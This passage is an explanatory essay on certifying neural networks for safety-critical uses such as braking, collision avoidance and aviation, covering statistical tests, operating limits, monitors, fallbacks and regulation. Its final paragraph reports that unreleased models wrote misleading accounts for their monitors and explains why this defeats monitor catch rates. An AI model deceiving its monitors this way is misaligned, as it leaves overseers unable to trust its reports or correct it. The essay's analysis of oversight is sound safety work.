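Levy and Perl propose turning statistical tests into a legal certificate. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require evidence that high-risk systems are safe but don't define an acceptable failure rate. Under the proposal, a public authority would first set the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of conditions to which it applies. The developer would then have to show by sampling that the system's probability of failure is no higher than δ. The tests need only the system's outputs, so an inspector could run them without seeing its weights.

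An emergency braking system, for example, has to recognise pedestrians through glare, a scratched lens or sensor noise. A program called RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of a picture and records, for each copy, the highest probability the network gives to any wrong label. If these probabilities follow a bell curve, directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often the probability of a wrong label would exceed a set level. A second program, gRoMA, averages the results over many pictures and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, the formula behind the test-set bound.

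The method's accuracy falls far short of the target in the example. Levy and Perl set δ at one failure per billion hours and suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the number of samples in advance. They don't give the result. If the target is treated as a probability per picture, a margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence requires

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures

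At a million pictures a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. It would be enough to test 4.6 billion pictures without a failure, by the same reasoning as the rule of three, so the test is this long mainly because of the formula chosen. The example also doesn't establish how a failure rate per picture relates to one per hour of driving.

RoMA can estimate tiny probabilities from a modest sample only because it assumes that the values follow a bell curve. On such a curve, about one value in a billion lies more than six standard deviations above the mean. A sample of 1,000 altered copies of an input will rarely include a value more than four standard deviations above the mean, so it cannot show whether the curve still holds at six. If one copy in a million triggers an unusual failure, a sample of 1,000 will miss it 99.9% of the time. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the method could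 certify an unsafe system in this way. On small collision-avoidance networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact failure probabilities, but an error of a hundredth of a percentage point would be 100,000 times a target of one in a billion.

The gRoMA score also starts only from pictures that the network labels correctly, so a pedestrian it already misses doesn't affect the score. The certificate doesn't cover attackers or unfamiliar inputs, and Levy and Perl have not yet certified a real system. The first stage of their proposal may be more useful than the second, because an authority that must publish a number must also admit that some failures are acceptable.

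### When the network changes

Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after every material update, because the old tests evaluated a different function. Miles driven before an update also tested a different function. Koopman told Streetsblog NYC (2026) that "when you make a big change to software, you might find new problems," and Waymo's school bus failures began with an update.

Waymo's crash comparison pools the miles from all its software releases, because smaller groups would give less certain results. If a company with Waymo's mileage replaced its software every six weeks, each version would drive about 24 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 90 crashes with injuries and five with serious injuries or deaths, while cars with Waymo's overall record would have about 16 injury crashes. The company would notice if an update doubled that to 32. But human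 drivers would average only about half a fatal crash over the same distance, so the company could not tell in six weeks whether an update had doubled the risk of death.

Conservative Bayesian inference lets engineers reuse some of the older evidence. They state only what they can defend about the failure rate and assume the worst about the rest. Suppose they are 95% sure that the old version causes at most 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles, and 95% sure that the update has made it no worse. Each judgement has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10%, whether or not the two judgements are independent. The engineers can therefore be at least 90% sure that the new version meets the limit of 0.3.

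They want to be 95% sure that the new version is no worse than the human rate of 1.2. The most pessimistic assumption consistent with their beliefs is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 0.3 and a 10% chance that it is just above 1.2. The probability of driving n miles without a death is e^(−an), where a is the death rate per mile. After n miles without a death, Bayes' rule gives

probability that the new version is good enough = 0.9e^(−an) / (0.9e^(−an) + 0.1e^(−bn))

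where a is 0.3 and b is 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. This reaches 95% after about 83 million miles, a third of the 250 million that the rule of three requires from scratch.

The saving depends on the engineers' confidence in the update. If they are 80% sure that it did no harm, they can be only 75% sure that the new version meets the stricter limit, and they need about 205 million miles. Their confidence in the update has to come from comparing the two versions on the same inputs, because none of the past miles involved the new version. That comparison can reveal only the harm that those inputs trigger.

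## Can limits and safeguards around the network make up for its failures?

Most safety engineers would assume that a network will sometimes fail and design the rest of the system so that its failures do little harm, rather than try to certify the network on its own. They limit the conditions in which the network is used, monitor it while it runs, and keep a fallback for when the system has to stop relying on it. The network can then fail much more often than the whole system is allowed to.

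In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) explain why networks need limits and safeguards more than ordinary software does. Programmers can sometimes make ordinary software extremely reliable because they have a specification to work from. Networks usually lack one, and their failures are so easy to find that a perfect network for a real task seems unlikely.

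### Limiting where the network works

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a system is allowed to operate. A robotaxi's ODD might be the mapped streets of one city, at up to 45 mph, when there is no snow. These limits keep snow out of the network's inputs without making the network any better at handling it.

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that uses two sets of conditions. The first describes the whole system's surroundings, such as geography and weather. The second describes the network's inputs in more detail, including the brightness and contrast of a camera image or the blur from vibration. Engineers use the second set to decide what training data to collect and what to monitor in flight. The permitted range of one quantity can depend on another, so a system might have a lower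 speed limit at night.

A single limit can be too crude. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines how much sensor noise a driving model can tolerate, and reports that one noise limit for all conditions was stricter than necessary in four of six driving scenarios. It recommends a separate limit for each scenario, which would let a car drive in more conditions but require it to recognise which scenario it was in. It also recommends limiting the rate of severe failures, because two disturbances can cause the same average error while one causes dangerous mistakes far more often.

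An input can also be unfamiliar even when it falls within every permitted range. A photograph of an aeroplane may have the same brightness, contrast and sharpness as the owners' photographs of cats and dogs. EASA therefore wants systems to monitor the distribution of their inputs as well as the ranges. A line of ordinary code can check a range, but monitoring the distribution requires the detection methods that often failed on dogs and textures.

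### Monitors and a simple backup

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a system while it is in use. EASA's guidance calls for monitors that check that the inputs are within the ODD, the outputs meet the expected performance, and the network's confidence is high enough. When a check fails, the system can warn a person or switch to its fallback.

The simplex design pairs the network with a fallback controller simple enough for engineers to verify. The network has control most of the time because it performs better. A switch, which engineers also verify, transfers control to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the system safe.

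Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the simple controller only brakes, at 5 metres per second squared. Braking takes 20²/(2 × 5), or 40 metres. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 10 metres. If the switch checks the gap ten times a second, the car may travel 2 metres more before the switch acts. The switch therefore has to take over before the gap falls below 52 metres, or slightly earlier if the network might be accelerating the car.

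Engineers can make this argument without analysing the network. However bad its steering and speed commands are, the car stops in time as long as the obstacle stays still, the brakes work and the measured gap is correct. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the 40 metres becomes 80, so engineers must either use the longer distance or exclude wet roads from the ODD. The measured gap is harder to guarantee. If the same network measures it and doesn't detect the obstacle, the switch won't act.

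### When the monitor and the network fail together

Suppose a network fails on 1 in 1,000 unfamiliar inputs and a monitor catches 90% of those failures. In a million unfamiliar inputs, the network fails 1,000 times and the monitor misses 100 of those failures, so the rate of uncaught failures is 1 in 10,000. A second monitor that caught 90% of the remaining failures would reduce that rate to 1 in 100,000.

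The calculation is correct only if the monitor catches 90% of the inputs the network fails on, but engineers may know only that it flags 90% of all unfamiliar inputs. In the example below, 1% of the unfamiliar inputs are especially strange, and both the network and the monitor do badly on them.

| | Less strange | Very strange | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
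| Network fails | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Monitor misses | 92,000 | 8,000 | 100,000 |
| Network fails and monitor misses | 9 | 720 | 729 |

The network still fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs and the monitor still flags 90%. But 729 failures get through instead of 100, even though the network's failures and the monitor's misses are unrelated within each column. In general,

chance that both fail = (network's failure rate) × (monitor's miss rate) + covariance

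The covariance measures how much the two tend to fail on the same inputs. Here the product of their failure rates is 0.0001 and the covariance is about 0.0006, so most of the remaining danger comes from their tendency to fail together.

A network and its monitor can easily fail on the same inputs, especially if the monitor uses the network's own features, as the detector that missed the dogs did. A monitor that uses radar is less likely to fail at the same time as a network that uses a camera, although heavy rain might impair both.

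Engineers can measure the overlap by testing the monitor on the network's failures, but this takes a lot of data. If they collect 100 failures and the monitor catches 90, they can conclude from the test-set bound, with 95% confidence, only that it catches about 78% or more. If the network fails on one in 1,000 unfamiliar inputs, finding 100 failures takes about 100,000 labelled ones, drawn from the same source as the inputs the system will meet.

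A simple backup offers a way around this problem, because engineers may be able to argue that it has no faults at all. According to Bensalem and colleagues, developers of safety-critical software already use this idea, called possible perfection. Suppose a backup that works correctly can prevent any failure of the network, and engineers are 99% sure that it has no faults. The chance that both fail is then at most 1% of the network's 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, or 1 in 100,000. Multiplying is valid because a fault in the backup is either present or absent, whatever the input. But the engineers' doubts about the backup must be unrelated to their estimate for the network, and a mistake in the requirements could affect both.

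The fallback adds risks of its own. A monitor that flags 90% of a million unfamiliar inputs hands control to the fallback 900,000 times, mostly when the network would have been right. If the fallback fails once in every 1,000 handovers, it causes 900 failures. Adding the 100 failures that the monitor misses in the simple calculation brings the total to 1,000, as many as the network would have caused without any safeguard.

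### Safety Nets

For a network with very few inputs, engineers can find every failure in advance by checking every combination of input values on a grid. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) for two open-source prototypes of aircraft collision avoidance systems, both simplified relatives of ACAS Xu. One tells pilots to turn and the other tells them to climb or descend.

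As in ACAS Xu, the networks replace a large table of advice. A system using the table would need at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a current flight computer may have half a gigabyte. But the networks get some of the table's entries wrong. A Safety Net is built by running the trained networks on every entry and putting the ones they get wrong in a small correction table. In use, the system looks in the correction table first and uses a network only if the situation isn't there. Its advice therefore always matches the original table at the grid points.

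| | Turning advice | Climb and descent advice |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs per network | 3 | 4 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MB | 1.4 MB |
| Memory for the correction table | 1.5 MB | 221.4 MB |

Both systems would fit on current aircraft hardware. On a workstation, they answered in less than a tenth of a millisecond, and the task allows a second. The climb and descent networks get about 800,000 of 36 million grid points wrong, which is why their correction table is so large. A worse network would need a larger table but would be just as safe. The researchers trained the networks on every grid point and kept none back for testing, because they wanted the networks to memorise the advice and there were no other inputs to prepare them for.

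Real aircraft can be between grid points, so the system uses the nearest point. If the 41 bearings in the turning grid are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and the system may treat another aircraft as up to 4.5 degrees from its true direction. At a distance of 10,000 feet, a 4.5-degree error places the aircraft about 800 feet to one side of its true position. The original table-based systems instead blend the values at neighbouring points. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier Safety Net that used formal verification to cover the regions between grid points, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

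The guarantee also covers a narrower range of flight conditions than a real system needs. The turning networks are designed for two aircraft that both fly at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots, whereas the standards for the real system go up to 600 knots. The networks don't take speed as an input, so something else would have to detect an aircraft flying too fast for the advice to apply. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range would take about 1.2 billion grid points per network, about 22,000 times the current number.

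The number of points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 40 values for each input, three inputs give 64,000 combinations, four give 2.6 million and ten give about 10¹⁶. A camera image has thousands of inputs. The method also needs the right answer at every point. The collision-avoidance researchers had a table of these answers from the start, but nobody has one for pedestrians. So Safety Nets work very well for compressing a table that people already trust, but they avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs by rounding every situation to one somebody has already checked.

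### What authorities and standards require

EASA's guidance asks developers for "learning assurance", meaning planned steps that give adequate confidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the network will cope with new data and disturbances. Conventional aircraft software follows a V-shaped process, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and then back up through tests of each stage. Learning assurance instead follows a W-shaped process, which Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021) describes as adding steps for data management, training and checking the learning process. Engineers then install the network on its intended hardware and check it again, because rounding or compression can change its outputs.

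The guidance covers only networks that stop learning before approval and remain under human oversight. EASA also said it would not initially accept networks trained on labelled examples in software at the two most critical assurance levels, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. This could rule out using them for collision avoidance, where wrong advice might steer one aircraft into another. Christensen and colleagues argue that Safety Nets meet several of EASA's objectives by design, including one that requires limits on errors with new data, which are hard to establish with statistical theory. Meeting these objectives would not by itself lift the restriction on critical software.

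Most of this is still not binding. EASA proposed detailed rules in November 2025 and produced a new draft of the guidance in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The draft, which was open for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to systems that operate with nobody present and networks that learn by trial and error (EASA, 2026).

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 addresses unknown hazardous scenarios. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises the steps. Developers set acceptance criteria for the risk that remains after they have dealt with the hazards they found. They evaluate the known scenarios, show that the risk from unknown ones also meets the criteria, and keep monitoring the vehicles in use to check their estimate. The standard requires evidence about how much harm the unknown scenarios will do, even though developers don't have to list them.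 Gathering that evidence involves all the difficulties of testing for rare events.

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022) covers restricting a vehicle's functions and handing over control as ways to reduce risk. It also covers remote workers whose instructions could create a hazard, such as the one who misidentified a school bus while assisting a Waymo car. It does not cover cybersecurity threats, so a developer needs other standards to address attacks. The 2022 edition is still the published version, although ISO began studying a working draft of its successor in July 2026.

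UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. A robotaxi company might claim that its cars stay on approved streets, and support the claim with the design of the map software and records of every departure. The standard lists topics the case must address, which should make it harder for a company to leave out an inconvenient one. The company must still argue convincingly on each topic. Engineers continue to build on the third edition, which dates from March 2023. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, April 2026) combines it with a newer international standard for automated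 driving.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and lists backup plans as one way to achieve robustness. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in July. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure (National Law Review), and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices (Leaseurope, 2026). In aviation, EASA wrote its proposed rules in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

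Bensalem and colleagues complained in 2023 that guidelines and standards offered only high-level principles and left developers to work out the methods. That is still largely true of the duty to be robust, which calls for an "appropriate" level without giving a number. Researchers have made some progress on the methods. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) presents a procedure for defining an operational design domain (ODD). For a collision-avoidance system, it produced a more detailed ODD than earlier attempts had. But if different procedures give the same system different boundaries, approval may depend partly on who defined them.

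### Recognising the boundary

One objection to ODDs is that the system has to detect when it is about to leave one. If a network can't recognise fog, a rule against driving in fog won't protect it.

Engineers can reply that some boundaries are much easier to recognise than the dangers they exclude. A map and a satellite receiver can keep a car off freeways, a clock can keep it off the road at night, and a person can suspend the service when the forecast is bad. Waymo was able to take its cars off freeways this way, even though the cars had repeatedly failed to recognise closed lanes there. But these boundaries are cruder, and Waymo's excluded every open lane as well as the closed ones.

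This reply works for conditions that engineers thought to exclude and can measure separately. It does not help with a child on a skateboard on an approved street in good weather. A wide safety margin, such as a low speed limit, may still reduce the harm, because a slower car can stop with less warning.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping when in doubt is not a safe rule for every system. A car can often pull over, but it may be in danger if it stops in the fast lane. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a drug controller that stops giving an antibiotic leaves the infection untreated.

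The fallback only has to keep things safe until something better can take over, but the time this takes varies widely. The vancomycin controller chooses a dose every 12 hours, so a doctor has time to review a doubtful case and prescribe the dose instead. A collision-avoidance system updates its advice every second. If it stops giving advice, the pilot still has other instruments and air traffic control, but may have very little time. EASA's September paper warns authorities that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and that people need training and a workable way to take over.

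Engineers can also restrict a system to conditions in which its fallback works. For example, they might allow a delivery drone to fly only away from crowds and where it can always glide to an empty field. This makes the drone less useful, and some tasks can't be restricted in this way. If landing safely requires recognising a clear patch of ground in a camera image, the fallback depends on the same kind of network it was supposed to replace.

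### Assistants without a narrow domain

A general-purpose assistant accepts almost any text, so its developers can't list its permitted inputs the way they could list a drone's weather limits. They can make it refuse certain topics, but people can phrase a request in endless ways, and restricting it to familiar requests would defeat much of its purpose. The AI Act also treats these models separately, regulating AI systems by the risks they pose but general-purpose models by their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026).

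Developers can instead limit what the assistant can do. A coding agent might work on a copy of the files, without internet access, and need a person's approval to delete anything or install its work on a live system. It can then do little irreversible damage by acting directly, however strange its input. A company can also deploy a general model for one narrow job, such as answering questions about train times, where an ordinary program can check the model's answers against the timetable, much as a proof checker checks proofs in mathematics.

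These restrictions become less practical as people give agents longer and more varied tasks. A person who has to approve hundreds of actions a day may stop reading them carefully, and an agent that can't send messages or spend money is no use for many errands. Limits on actions also don't stop harmful advice, since someone may act on it. Developers can have another language model monitor the assistant's output, but if the two learned from much the same text, both may fail on the same inputs.

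Mills's sources said that unreleased models sometimes wrote misleading accounts for their monitors, which is a worse problem than the one in the calculation above. The covariance there comes from inputs that happen to be hard for both the network and its monitor. If a model can produce whatever its monitor accepts, the two fail together far more often, so a 90% catch rate measured on accidental failures would not apply. A restriction that doesn't rely on judging the model's output, such as no internet access, would still hold unless the model found a way around it.
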